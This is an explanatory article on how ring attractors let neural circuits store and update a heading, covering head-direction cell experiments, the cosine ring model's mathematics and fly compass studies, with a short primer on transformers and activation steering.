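# Continuous attractors and how neural networks store and update cyclic state

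## Head-direction cells, attractors and transformers: the background

An animal turning in the dark cannot see which way it faces, so it has to remember its previous direction and use signals from its own movement to update it. In mammals, this direction is represented by head-direction cells, neurons that each fire when the head points in a particular direction. The leading explanation of how these cells hold an angle is the ring attractor, a circuit whose neurons excite and inhibit one another so that the network can settle at any point around a closed loop. Ring attractors belong to a wider family, the continuous attractors, which neuroscientists use to explain several kinds of short-term memory. Artificial neural networks also have to handle values that wrap around, such as the day of the week, and how far they use similar mechanisms is an open question.

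### The sense of direction in the dark

Mittelstaedt and Mittelstaedt studied path integration, the ability to keep track of position and direction by adding up one's own movements. The review *How the cerebellum may monitor sensory information for spatial representation* describes their experiment, in which gerbils searched a circular arena for their pups, sometimes by winding routes, and then ran straight back to a nest at the edge, even in darkness. While a mother was picking up a pup, the experimenters also turned the platform too slowly for her to notice. A second review, *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation*, reports that after a turn of 37 degrees, with an acceleration of at most 0.24 degrees per second squared, her return path was off by a similar angle. A rapid turn did not cause this error, presumably because the semicircular canals of the inner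 ear detected it and she could allow for it. The mothers were steering by a stored direction, which became wrong when they were turned without sensing it.

James Ranck found the first head-direction cell by chance on 15 January 1984. According to Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019), in *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior*, he was aiming for the subiculum of a rat, but his electrodes landed in the adjacent postsubiculum. Full papers followed six years later. Taube (2025), in *The Discovery of Head Direction Cells*, explains that a colleague, Robert Muller, persuaded Ranck to wait until the laboratory had a video system that could track two lights on the animal's head to measure its direction. Jeffrey Taube then made most of the recordings in 1987.

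In *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, the first of two papers, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) recorded 239 cells from 16 rats. The rats looked for food pellets in a grey cylinder 76 centimetres across, where a white card on the wall was the only deliberate landmark. About a quarter of the cells (61) were head-direction cells, and the team measured 24 of these in detail. Each cell fired fastest, at 35 spikes per second on average, when the rat's head pointed in a single preferred direction. Its rate fell in a nearly straight line on either side, and the cell was almost silent outside a range of about 90 degrees. The preferred directions covered the whole circle evenly, so the cells active at any moment are those that prefer directions close to the current heading, and the population as a whole represents one angle. The rat's place in the cylinder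 had little effect on the firing, and each cell kept its preferred direction for days.

The companion paper tested the effect of changing the surroundings. When Taube and colleagues rotated the card, the preferred directions rotated by nearly the same angle. When they removed the card, the cells fired as strongly and as selectively as before, but in 8 of 13 cells the preferred direction had moved by at least 24 degrees. In the two cases where the team recorded two cells at once, both cells always shifted together. Landmarks thus set the reference direction, but the cells can fire selectively without them.

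Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, note that head-direction cells keep their tuning in darkness but that it gradually drifts, especially if the animal moves around. *Maintaining a Cognitive Map in Darkness* reports that the drift becomes significant at two minutes, with errors about equally likely in either direction. van der Goes, Voigts and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated head direction representations in mouse anterodorsal thalamic nucleus and retrosplenial cortex*, attribute the drift to random errors in adding up angular velocity. Error builds up similarly in behaviour. In *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction*, mice that searched longer in the dark missed their home base by more.

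Movement signals help sustain directional firing as well as keep it accurate. Dudchenko and colleagues report that damage to the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear and their pathways, abolishes directional firing in at least two of the brain areas that contain head-direction cells. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022) spun rats at average speeds of roughly 110 to 270 degrees per second. Under disorienting conditions, the cells kept firing, but no longer according to direction. When the rats could see landmarks, the cells' preferred directions stayed stable.

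Researchers have since found head-direction cells in mice, chinchillas, bats and macaques, and similar neurons in fruit flies. What the cells contribute to behaviour is less clear, because lesions to the head-direction system often cause only mild problems with navigation.

A single neuron could not hold a heading for minutes. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, write that a single neuron can usually add up its inputs over 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 100 seconds for a circuit with a continuous attractor. The longer memory comes from interactions between the cells, and describing it requires a few terms from dynamical systems theory.

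### States, attractors and stability

A dynamical system is a set of variables and the rules for how they change over time. The values of the variables at one moment are the system's state. The state of a network of 1,000 neurons is often simplified to their 1,000 firing rates, which together define a single point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A fixed point is a state that the rules leave unchanged. Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow.

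A ball that moves with a lot of friction, so that it stops where the ground is level, illustrates stability. At the bottom of a bowl the ball is stable, because it rolls back after a small push in any direction. On a hilltop it is unstable, because even the slightest displacement grows. In a circular trough, the ball rolls back if pushed up the wall but stays at its new place if pushed along the trough, because the bottom is level all the way around. This is neutral stability, in which a displacement neither shrinks nor grows. Since the ball is stable across the trough and neutral along it, calling a state "stable" without naming a direction can mislead.

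Close to a fixed point, a linear approximation describes how small displacements change. Usually, along certain directions, a displacement stays on the same line and only changes in length, at a rate given by that direction's eigenvalue. In a system that runs in continuous time, the displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is negative, stays the same if it is zero and grows if it is positive. In a network that updates in steps, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue, so the displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, about 35 per cent of a displacement is left after ten steps, while with 1.1 it grows to about 2.6 times its original size. If the eigenvalues are complex, the displacement also rotates.

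In a continuous-time model of a ring attractor, one eigenvalue is zero, in the direction that shifts the activity along the ring, and all the others are negative (*Stability of working memory in continuous attractor networks*). Researchers can look for the same pattern in artificial networks. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* searched numerically for states that the trained network's update left almost unchanged when the network received no input, then linearized the update around each one. Such an analysis covers only small pushes, so it doesn't show whether the network would return after a large one.

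Neutral stability also lets noise move the state. Khona and Fiete explain that a continuous attractor removes noise that pushes the state away from it, while noise that pushes the state along it accumulates. The variance of the stored value grows in proportion to elapsed time and falls in proportion to the number of neurons. The random drift of head-direction cells in darkness fits this account, although random errors in the movement signals would produce the same kind of drift.

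### Four systems that look like a circle

A plot of a network's states may show a circle for very different reasons. In a ring attractor, the circle is a continuous set of resting states. The head-direction system should work this way, because a rat that holds its head still at any angle, whether 40, 41 or 137 degrees, needs a stored value that stays at that angle.

A limit cycle is also a closed loop that attracts nearby states, but the state keeps moving around it without any input. Networks that produce rhythmic movement are the usual example. *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion* reports a repeating orbit of this general kind in recorded neural activity. A limit cycle can keep time, but it would be poorly suited to storing head direction, because the stored direction would change while the head stayed still.

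A ring of discrete attractors has separate resting states arranged in a circle, as if the groove in the trough now had seven dents. After a light push along the groove, the ball rolls back into its dent, but a harder push moves it into the next one. A ring attractor can become a ring of discrete attractors by accident. Skaggs and colleagues point out that large irregularities in the connections of their model may leave strong attractors at only a few points on the circle.

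The last case has no dynamics. Suppose a programmer writes a lookup table with one row for each day of the week, and each row stores the coordinates of one of seven points spaced evenly around a circle. A plot of the table shows a circle, but nothing in the table moves, and if someone changes one of the numbers, nothing changes it back. The programmer can add a second table that gives the next day for each day. The program then answers questions about tomorrow correctly, and it would still do so if the programmer shuffled the seven points or replaced their coordinates with random numbers.

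| System | State without input | After a small push off the circle | After a small push along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring attractor | Stays where it is | Returns to the circle | Stays at the new place |
| Limit cycle | Keeps going round | Returns to the circle | Keeps going round, ahead of or behind its old timing |
| Ring of discrete attractors | Settles in one of the resting states | Returns to the resting state | Returns to the resting state |
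| Lookup table | No rule for change | No correction | No correction |

Khona and Fiete warn that finding activity confined to a simple shape in neural recordings does not prove that a circuit has an attractor, because the circuit may only be passing on inputs that already have that shape. The stronger test is whether the shape persists when those inputs are gone, for example during sleep.

### The parts of a transformer

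Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens of them. Each layer typically contains two blocks. The attention block lets a token position take in information from earlier positions. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear function to its vector. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there:

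new vector = old vector + output of the block

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

An attention block computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, then averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the program caches them. Information from earlier positions can therefore reach a later token both through the cached keys and values and through the text the model has already produced.

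Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. In the most common method, a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at some layer. The vector might be the average activation for prompts about Friday minus the average for prompts about Monday. The change then passes through the remaining layers and can affect later tokens through the cache and the generated text.

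Applying the idea of an attractor to a transformer takes some care. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same update to one state, so "returning after a push" has a clear meaning. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A push could therefore fade from layer to layer but persist from token to token, or the reverse.

### Cyclic state, ordinal state and three questions

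Cyclic state is a stored value that returns to its start after a fixed amount of change. Examples are headings, weekdays, months and counts modulo *n*, which start again from zero when they reach *n*. Ordinal state, such as a rank or the number of characters so far in a line of text, has an order but no wrap-around, so its first and last values are far apart rather than adjacent. A circle is a natural shape for cyclic values and an open curve for ordinal ones. Either kind can be continuous, like a heading, which can take any angle, or discrete, like the days of the week.

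Finding the seven weekdays arranged in a circle inside a language model shows the shape of the representations, but not whether the model computes by moving around that circle. When asked which day comes three days after Friday, the model might rotate a vector by three sevenths of a full circle, or it might have learned the answer "Monday" as a separate fact. Even if it does rotate a vector, a researcher would still need to test stability, meaning whether a state pushed off the circle returns to it and whether a push along the circle persists, fades or grows.

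## How a ring attractor holds an angle and turns it

The theory of ring attractors grew out of work on sheets of neurons in which each cell excites its near neighbours and inhibits cells further away. Shun-ichi Amari analysed such sheets in 1977 and found that a patch of activity can sustain itself in them. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for simulating continuous attractors, traces the current models to that analysis. In 1995 Skaggs and colleagues published a ring model of the rat's head-direction system, with extra cells that move the activity around the ring when the animal turns and others that keep it aligned with landmarks. A year later Kechen Zhang worked out how the connections have to change for the activity to move around the ring without changing shape.

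### Neurons on a ring

The model has *N* neurons with evenly spaced preferred angles, so a network of 360 neurons has one neuron for every degree. The neurons form a ring when ordered by preferred angle, but they need not lie in a circle in the brain.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, describe the activity of neuron *j* with this equation:

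τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)] r_k + c

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ_j is the preferred angle of neuron *j*, h_j is its total input activity and r_j is its firing rate. The response is threshold-linear: r_j equals h_j when h_j is positive and is zero otherwise.
- τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly a neuron reacts. Noorman and colleagues use 0.1 seconds. The term −h_j is a leak. If it acted alone, 37 per cent of the activity would remain after 0.1 seconds and 5 per cent after 0.3 seconds.
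- The sum collects the input from all the neurons in the ring. It multiplies each firing rate r_k by the weight of the connection from neuron *k* to neuron *j*, and dividing by *N* keeps the total from growing with the size of the network.
- J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) is the symmetric part of the weight, which is the same in both directions between two neurons. J_I is a negative number that applies equally to every pair, and so provides broad inhibition. J_E sets the strength of the tuned part, which is most positive between neurons with the same preferred angle and most negative between neurons with opposite ones.
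- v sin(θ_j − θ_k) is the velocity part. When *v* is positive, each neuron excites the cells at larger angles than its own and inhibits the cells at smaller angles. The value of *v* is proportional to the angular velocity of the head, so it is zero when the head is still.
- *c* is a constant input, which Noorman and colleagues set to 1. It is the same for every neuron and therefore carries no information about direction.

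If J_E = 4 and J_I = −2, the symmetric weight is 2 between neurons with the same preferred angle, zero between neurons 60 degrees apart and −6 between neurons on opposite sides of the ring. Neurons less than 60 degrees apart therefore excite each other, and those farther apart inhibit each other. A bump would still form without direct excitation. With J_I = −10, for example, every weight would be negative, but neighbours would inhibit each other less than distant neurons do. Noorman and colleagues call the two parts of the weight "local excitation" and "broad inhibition", but note that the tuned part can be positive or negative.

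### How the bump forms and stays in place

Suppose the head is still (*v* = 0) and all the neurons are almost equally active, but those near 40 degrees fire slightly more than the rest. If this unevenness has the shape of a cosine, the tuned weights feed it back to each neuron multiplied by J_E/2, because the average of a squared cosine around the circle is one half. The leak removes it at a rate of 1 in the same units, so the unevenness grows if J_E is above 2. With J_E = 4, the feedback is twice the leak, and the unevenness grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.1 seconds.

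Growth stops because firing rates cannot fall below zero. As the peak at 40 degrees rises, inhibition silences the neurons on the far side of the ring, and silent neurons contribute nothing to the feedback. With J_E = 4 the network comes to rest when exactly half of the ring is active. The tuned feedback then equals the leak. For J_I = −2 and *c* = 1, the resting input is 1.57 times the cosine of the distance from the peak:

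| Distance from the peak | Symmetric weight from the peak neuron | Total input *h* | Firing rate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 45° | 0.83 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 90° | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | −4.83 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 180° | −6.00 | −1.57 | 0 |

These numbers are consistent with the equation. The average firing rate around the ring is 0.5, so the broad inhibition contributes −2 × 0.5 = −1 and cancels the constant input. The cosine-weighted average firing rate is 0.393, and multiplying it by J_E gives 1.57, the height of the bump. The bump therefore generates exactly the input it needs to persist.

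The width of the activity bump depends only on J_E, and a larger J_E makes it narrower. A cosine model needs a J_E of about 22 and stronger inhibition to match the 90-degree firing range that Taube and colleagues measured in rats.

Nothing in this calculation depended on the number 40. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, prove the general result for a ring with a continuous range of preferred angles. If a pattern of activity is a resting state, so is the same pattern rotated by any amount, because the weights depend only on the difference between two angles and rotation leaves every difference unchanged. One bump thus implies a whole circle of them, and this circle of resting states is the ring attractor. (A network with only a handful of neurons needs precisely tuned weights to have the same property.)

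Khona and Fiete list three ingredients that are generally sufficient to build a continuous attractor. First, something must keep the activity bounded, and in this model inhibition does so. Second, neurons must compete strongly enough for a pattern to form, with excitation (or weaker inhibition) between nearby neurons and inhibition over a wider range. Third, the weights must have a continuous symmetry, such as the rotational symmetry of the ring.

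Symmetric weights also ensure that the activity comes to rest, provided the neurons' response is bounded and increasing. Wang and Zhang construct an energy function, a single number computed from the state of the whole network, which falls under these conditions until the network reaches a resting state. In a ring attractor, all angles share the same lowest energy, like the level bottom of the circular trough.

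The shape of the weights determines how many bumps can form. A single cosine allows only one, but Wang and Zhang also studied weights with a second component, cos 2(θ_j − θ_k), which peaks twice around the circle. In simulations with the same weights, the activity settled into one or two bumps, depending on its starting state. Two bumps that rotated at half the speed of the head would be hard to detect by recording one cell at a time, because each cell would still have a single preferred direction.

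### Moving the bump with a velocity signal

The bump moves slightly towards larger angles when activity rises on its leading side and falls on its trailing side. The required change at each angle is proportional to the negative of the bump's slope there. Weights shaped like the derivative of the symmetric weights produce this change.

The proof takes a few lines. Let w(x) be the symmetric weight between two neurons whose angles differ by *x*, and let the added velocity weight be g w′(x), a multiple *g* of its derivative. Assume that there are so many neurons that the angle θ is effectively continuous. Let U(θ) be the resting bump and R[w] the input that the firing of this bump produces through the weights *w*. At rest, the leak balances the inputs:

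0 = −U + R[w] + c

Differentiating this equation with respect to θ removes the constant *c*. The derivative of the recurrent input is the input that the differentiated weights would produce, so:

U′ = R[w′]

Now suppose that the bump moves at a constant speed *s* without changing shape, so that the activity at time *t* is U(θ − st). The left side of the network equation becomes −τ s U′. On the right, the leak, the symmetric input and the constant still cancel, and only the velocity input is left:

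−τ s U′ = g R[w′] = g U′

The two sides are equal if *s* = −*g*/τ, so the moving bump is an exact solution. Its speed is |*g*|/τ, where τ is the time constant, and its direction depends on the sign of *g*.

In the cosine model, the derivative of J_I + J_E cos x is −J_E sin x. The velocity weight v sin x is thus the derivative multiplied by g = −v/J_E, and the bump moves at:

speed = v/(J_E τ)

With J_E = 4, τ = 0.1 seconds and v = 0.4, the speed is 0.4/(4 × 0.1) = 1 radian per second, or about 57 degrees per second. The activity of a single neuron gives the same speed. In the bump from the table, a neuron 90 degrees ahead of the peak has zero input at rest. The sine weights add 0.157 to this input, so the neuron's activity begins to rise at 0.157/0.1 = 1.57 per second. A bump with a height of 1.57 moving toward the neuron at 1 radian per second should raise its activity at the same rate.

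For the bump to follow a head turning at angular velocity ω, the velocity signal v must equal J_E τ ω. A signal 2 per cent too strong puts the stored heading about 7 degrees ahead after one full turn. Barry and Burgess (2014), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*, suggest that the brain could use environmental cues or angular velocity signals to calibrate the connections.

With many neurons, and with weights that follow the velocity signal immediately, the bump's speed is proportional to *v* however fast the head turns, because the derivation did not assume slow turning. Any limit on turning speed has to come from how real neurons supply the sine weights.

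### Side rings

Read literally, the equation requires every connection in the ring to change strength whenever the head turns. In *A theory of neural integration in the head-direction system*, Hahnloser, Xie and Seung consider it more plausible that velocity changes firing rates than that it multiplies connection strengths. Direct changes in strength are still possible, because some neurons contact the output fibres of others and can adjust their signals there.

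Skaggs and colleagues avoided the problem by adding two rings of "rotation cells", one for right turns and one for left turns. The head-direction cell at the same angle and the vestibular system both excite each rotation cell, which fires only if both inputs are active. Right rotation cells excite the head-direction cells just to their right, and left rotation cells excite those just to their left. When the animal turns right, the right rotation cells at the bump's current position fire and excite its right flank, so the bump shifts to the right. The rotation cells at the new position then fire and push it further. The bump keeps moving until the vestibular signal stops, and a stronger signal moves it faster.

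A simplified calculation shows how these fixed connections reproduce the sine weights. Suppose that each side-ring cell immediately copies the firing rate of its partner in the central ring, multiplied by a gain. The gain is b + kω in one side ring and b − kω in the other. Each side ring projects back to the central ring with cosine weights of strength *K*, displaced by an angle δ in its own direction. The combined effect on two central neurons whose angles differ by *x* is:

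(b + kω) K cos(x − δ) + (b − kω) K cos(x + δ) = 2bK cos δ cos x + 2kωK sin δ sin x

The cosine term is always present and adds to J_E. The sine term is the velocity weight, v = 2kωK sin δ. When the head is still, the gains are equal and the two displacements cancel. With K = 2, an offset of 30 degrees and gains of 0.7 and 0.3, the side rings give v = 0.4, the value in the worked example. Noorman and colleagues similarly treat the sine term in their equation as an approximation to two side rings that react much faster than the central one. The fruit fly's compass circuit has this three-ring layout.

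The central ring can even be left out. Hahnloser and colleagues analysed a network with just two rings, each with displaced connections, and found that it has a top speed. As the velocity signal grows, one of the rings eventually falls silent, and the bump then depends on the displaced connections of the other. If these have the shape J cos(x − α), where α is the displacement, they are equivalent to a symmetric part J cos α cos x and a velocity part J sin α sin x. The formula from the cosine model then gives:

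top speed = tan(α)/τ

With a time constant of 0.1 seconds and a displacement of 10 degrees, the bump can turn at most about 100 degrees per second. A time constant of 0.01 seconds raises the limit to about 1,000 degrees per second, which is why earlier models assumed very fast synapses. Hahnloser and colleagues reach similar speeds with slow synapses by using larger displacements. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the limit is close to 1,000 degrees per second at a displacement of 60 degrees, and it rises without bound as the displacement approaches 90 degrees.

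The bump must also move at the right speed below its maximum. In simulations by Hahnloser and colleagues, the bump's speed was proportional to the velocity signal over almost the whole range when the tuned connections within each ring were as strong as those between the rings. With other ratios of these strengths, the bump moved too slowly or too fast. The best networks had mainly inhibition within each ring and excitation between the two, which kept both rings active even during fast turns.

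The bumps on the two rings also sit slightly apart, which might explain why some cells in the thalamus anticipate the animal's heading and cells in the postsubiculum do not. During a right turn, the ring for right turns is more active. A thalamic cell that follows the more active ring would therefore respond to a heading slightly ahead of the true one, while a postsubicular cell that averages the two rings would not.

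In the classical models, one side ring's activity falls by as much as the other's rises. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, show that this symmetry is unnecessary. In their model, the velocity signal reaches every cell in a side ring equally, and accurate tracking requires only that the difference in activity between the two rings be proportional to angular velocity. Both rings can therefore become more active during a turn in either direction, as long as one increases more than the other.

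### What makes the circuit an integrator

An integrator adds up its input over time. Here the input is angular velocity, and the running total is the heading.

The total has to persist when the input stops. In the ring, feedback replaces the activity that leaks away, so without noise a bump could stay at its last position indefinitely.

The bump's velocity must also be proportional to the velocity of the turn. A 90-degree turn then moves the bump by 90 degrees whether the turn takes half a second or three seconds, and an equal turn back returns the bump to its starting point. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, examined this requirement in two dimensions. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, and the model represents them as a sheet of neurons with a repeating pattern of activity. As in the ring,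 neurons with opposite displacements balance each other at rest, and unequal velocity signals move the pattern. Burak and Fiete argue that accurate tracking is equivalent to a linear relationship between the pattern's speed and the animal's speed.

Their best networks came close to this ideal. One noise-free simulation had 128 × 128 neurons, with connections that wrapped around at the edges. It followed a recorded rat trajectory of about 260 metres over 20 minutes with a final error below 15 centimetres. In another network, without the wrap-around connections, the pattern did not move when the rat ran slower than about 10 centimetres per second. These missed movements added up, and the simulated cells no longer fired in a regular grid of places.

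Wrap-around needs no special step in the ring model. The sine and cosine have the same values after a full turn, so neurons at 359 and 1 degrees have the same connection as any other pair 2 degrees apart. At 1 radian per second, the bump returns to its starting point after about 6.3 seconds. Because 10 degrees and 370 degrees are the same state, the bump doesn't record how many turns the animal has made.

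The ring corrects some errors but not others. Any disturbance to the activity can be split into waves that repeat once, twice or more around the ring. Wang and Zhang show that waves missing from the weights decay by the leak alone. In the cosine model, this applies to every wave that repeats twice or more. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, only 5 per cent of the amplitude of these waves remains after 0.3 seconds. Small errors in the height or width of the example bump also fade, with time constants of about 0.07 and 0.18 seconds.

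If the bump shifts along the ring, it stays shifted, like the ball in the trough. Many disturbances both distort the bump and shift it. If a burst of noise excites the neurons on one side of the peak, the bump soon regains its normal shape but ends up turned slightly towards that side. Because the bump looks normal again, the ring alone contains no information that could reveal the error in its angle.

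### How landmarks correct the stored angle

Only information from outside the ring can correct errors along it, such as the drift of head-direction cells in darkness.

In the model by Skaggs and colleagues, this information comes from visual feature detectors. Each detector responds to one visual feature at one angle relative to the head, such as a card straight in front of the animal. At first, every detector has weak connections to all the head-direction cells. These connections then change by a Hebbian rule. While a detector is active, its connections to strongly active head-direction cells strengthen, and those to weakly active or silent cells weaken. When the detector is silent, its connections stay the same.

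Suppose the card is far away and the rat faces 30 degrees whenever it looks straight at the card. If the stored heading is correct, the cells for 30 degrees are active each time, and the detector becomes strongly connected to those cells alone. Later, after the bump has drifted to 50 degrees in the dark, the lights come on and the rat faces the card again. The detector excites the cells at 30 degrees, on one flank of the bump, and the bump moves towards them.

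In the cosine model, a weak landmark input with the shape L cos(θ − θ_L), where *L* is its strength and θ_L the angle that it indicates, turns the bump at a rate of:

(L/(Aτ)) sin(θ_L − ψ)

Here *A* is the height of the bump and ψ is its current angle. With A = 1.57, τ = 0.1 seconds and L = 0.05, one twentieth of the constant input, an error of 20 degrees shrinks to about 7 degrees in a little over three seconds. While the landmark is visible, only one angle is stable, so errors along the ring also fade. When the lights go out again, the bump keeps the corrected angle and the ring becomes neutrally stable again.

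The same learning rule limits the influence of unreliable landmarks. If the card's direction varies a lot, its detector is active together with many different head-direction cells, and its connections become weak and spread out. Skaggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knierim and others had rats forage in a cylinder with a card on the wall. They dizzied half the rats before each training session, so that the card appeared in a different direction relative to the rats' internal heading each time. In later recordings, the card controlled these rats' head-direction cells much more weakly than those of the other rats. The model also predicts that a landmark at the edge of the cylinder should control the cells more strongly than one halfway to the centre, because the direction of a nearby object changes more as the rat moves.

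Landmarks and movement signals can conflict. If an experimenter rotates the visual cues while the rat stays still, the detectors push the bump towards a new angle although the vestibular system detects no turn. In the model, the outcome depends on the strength of the connections and on what the rat has learned about the cues. In recordings from the anterior thalamus, the cells sometimes followed the cues and sometimes kept their original directions.

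## Evidence that brains contain ring attractors

The ring model describes a whole population of neurons, but theorists built it from recordings of one or a few cells at a time. Testing it directly required methods that could measure many cells at once. The best evidence now comes from fruit flies, where researchers can image and stimulate the compass neurons and trace their wiring, and from mice, where they have recorded groups of head-direction cells during both waking and sleep.

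### What a continuous attractor predicts

Khona and Fiete give five predictions by which researchers can recognise a continuous attractor in a brain circuit:

- The activity stays on or near a set of states with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. For head direction, this set should be a ring.
- After a push away from these states, the activity quickly returns to them.
- The same set of states persists over time, in different surroundings, in sleep, and when the circuit receives no input that favours one stored value over another.
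- If the circuit is an integrator, equal changes in the outside variable take up equal lengths of the set. A turn from 10 to 20 degrees should move the state as far along the ring as a turn from 200 to 210 degrees.
- The wiring has a matching structure and symmetry. Khona and Fiete count this as strong support, although in theory it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Khona and Fiete treat the persistence of activity without input about heading as the decisive test for a ring attractor. A circuit that merely passes on its inputs can also produce a ring-shaped plot of activity and return to the ring after a disturbance. For example, if 100 unconnected neurons each receive a signal about the animal's heading, that signal soon restores their usual pattern when their activity is disturbed.

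*Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* fitted a model to recordings from the mouse anterodorsal thalamus, one of the main head-direction areas, and gave the model the mouse's measured heading as an input. The fitted model had a ring of fixed points, but the heading input determined which one applied. The ring is therefore not evidence that the thalamus would hold a heading without that input.

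Some circuits that once looked like attractors do not meet these criteria well. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges of a particular orientation, which is also a circular variable, and theorists have modelled them as a ring attractor. But Khona and Fiete point out that the cells respond later to illusory edges than to real ones, which suggests that other areas drive the illusory responses. The cells' activity also seems to fluctuate too quickly during sleep for an attractor. Khona and Fiete lean towards the view that input mostly determines the activity.

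### Creating a bump in the fly's brain

The fly's compass neurons, called E-PG neurons, have branches in a doughnut-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body. The branches are arranged around the doughnut in order of the neurons' preferred headings, so researchers can see the activity bump through a microscope if the neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman published such images in 2015. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list the signs of a ring attractor in these images. The bump followed a visual stimulus and persisted after the stimulus was gone. When the fly saw two competing stimuli, the bump locked onto one and only occasionally switched. When a stimulus moved, the bump either slid or jumped to the new position.

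Persistence could also have other causes, such as a slow process inside each neuron. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested the circuit more directly by creating bumps themselves. They held flies in place under a microscope with their wings free to beat, and a display of lights around each fly rotated in proportion to its attempted turns. The compass neurons formed a single bump about 90 degrees wide, whether the display showed one bar or a more complex scene.

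The team then gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could excite the neurons in one part of the ellipsoid body. As a new bump grew there, the old one shrank and disappeared. After the team turned the laser off, the new bump settled at the height that visual stimuli normally produce. In darkness, the bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

This experiment pushed the state both off the ring and along it. The bump's abnormal height faded, as expected after a push off the ring, while its new angle remained. The lasting change also shows that the compass neurons help generate the stored heading. If they only copied it from another circuit, their original bump should have come back when the laser stopped.

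Kim and colleagues also tested whether the old bump vanished because the new one blocked sensory signals to the rest of the ring. They excited two places at once, keeping the laser power constant at one and raising it at the other. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first, which suggests that the neurons inhibit one another. A winner-take-all circuit, in which separate groups of neurons compete regardless of their angles, would also produce this suppression, but its bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. The bumps in the flies instead drifted gradually through neighbouring positions.

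Kim and colleagues also compared two versions of the ring model. One had cosine-shaped connections across the whole ring, as in Noorman and colleagues' equation. The other had narrow excitation between neighbours and uniform inhibition. With cosine connections, a longer jump should need a stronger input. The laser power needed for jumps of 90 and 180 degrees did not differ significantly, which favours narrow excitation. The cosine model is therefore a useful simplification for the fly, but it probably doesn't describe the fly's connections accurately.

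These flies provided little evidence of integration, because the bump persisted in darkness but seldom followed their attempts to turn. Kim and colleagues suggest that tethering deprived the flies of signals from their halteres, small organs that sense rotation. In walking flies, the bump follows turns in darkness more reliably.

### The neurons that shift the bump

In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) found that P-EN neurons in flies are counterparts of the rotation cells in the model by Skaggs and colleagues. They recorded the neurons while the flies walked on an air-supported ball.

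The anatomy suggests how the P-EN neurons move the bump. The compass neurons send the bump from the ellipsoid body to the protocerebral bridge, which has a left and a right half. The P-EN neurons carry signals from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body, shifted clockwise if the signals come from the left half and counterclockwise if they come from the right. When the fly turns left, the P-EN neurons on the left should fire more and pull the bump clockwise.

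Recordings from 12 single P-EN neurons matched this scheme. Neurons on the right side of the brain fired more during right turns and less during left turns, and those on the left did the opposite. P-EN neurons also had a preferred heading. Their spikes came about 0.12 seconds after the peak of the turning speed, so the neurons were responding to turns rather than causing them.

If the P-EN neurons move the bump, their activity should be ahead of it. Turner-Evans and colleagues imaged both populations at once, in two colours. In the ellipsoid body, the P-EN bump was less than 6 degrees ahead during turns slower than 30 degrees per second and about 21 degrees ahead at 150 to 180 degrees per second. When they swapped the colours, the lead at high speed was only about 7 degrees, so its true size is uncertain.

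The team also blocked the output of the P-EN neurons with a mutation that takes effect at 31 °C. The compass bump became weaker and more variable than in control flies, although the flies walked just as much. The team's model predicted that the bump would also move less, but it often drifted instead. The P-EN neurons thus help sustain the bump, but the experiment doesn't show whether they alone move it.

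### Does the fly's bump have preferred headings?

The compass neurons form only eight groups, spaced 45 degrees apart. A network this small might be a ring of discrete attractors, in which case the bump would drift towards the nearest attractor whenever the fly stood still.

Noorman and colleagues recorded the bump in ten flies that walked on a ball in darkness for five 20-minute trials each. They compared the bump's position at the beginning and end of every pause longer than 300 milliseconds. The drift was usually close to zero, and in some pauses the bump stayed in place for several seconds. The final positions were spread around the ring much like the initial ones, with no sign of preferred headings. In several flies, the bump also moved at a consistent speed for a given turning speed, wherever it was on the ring.

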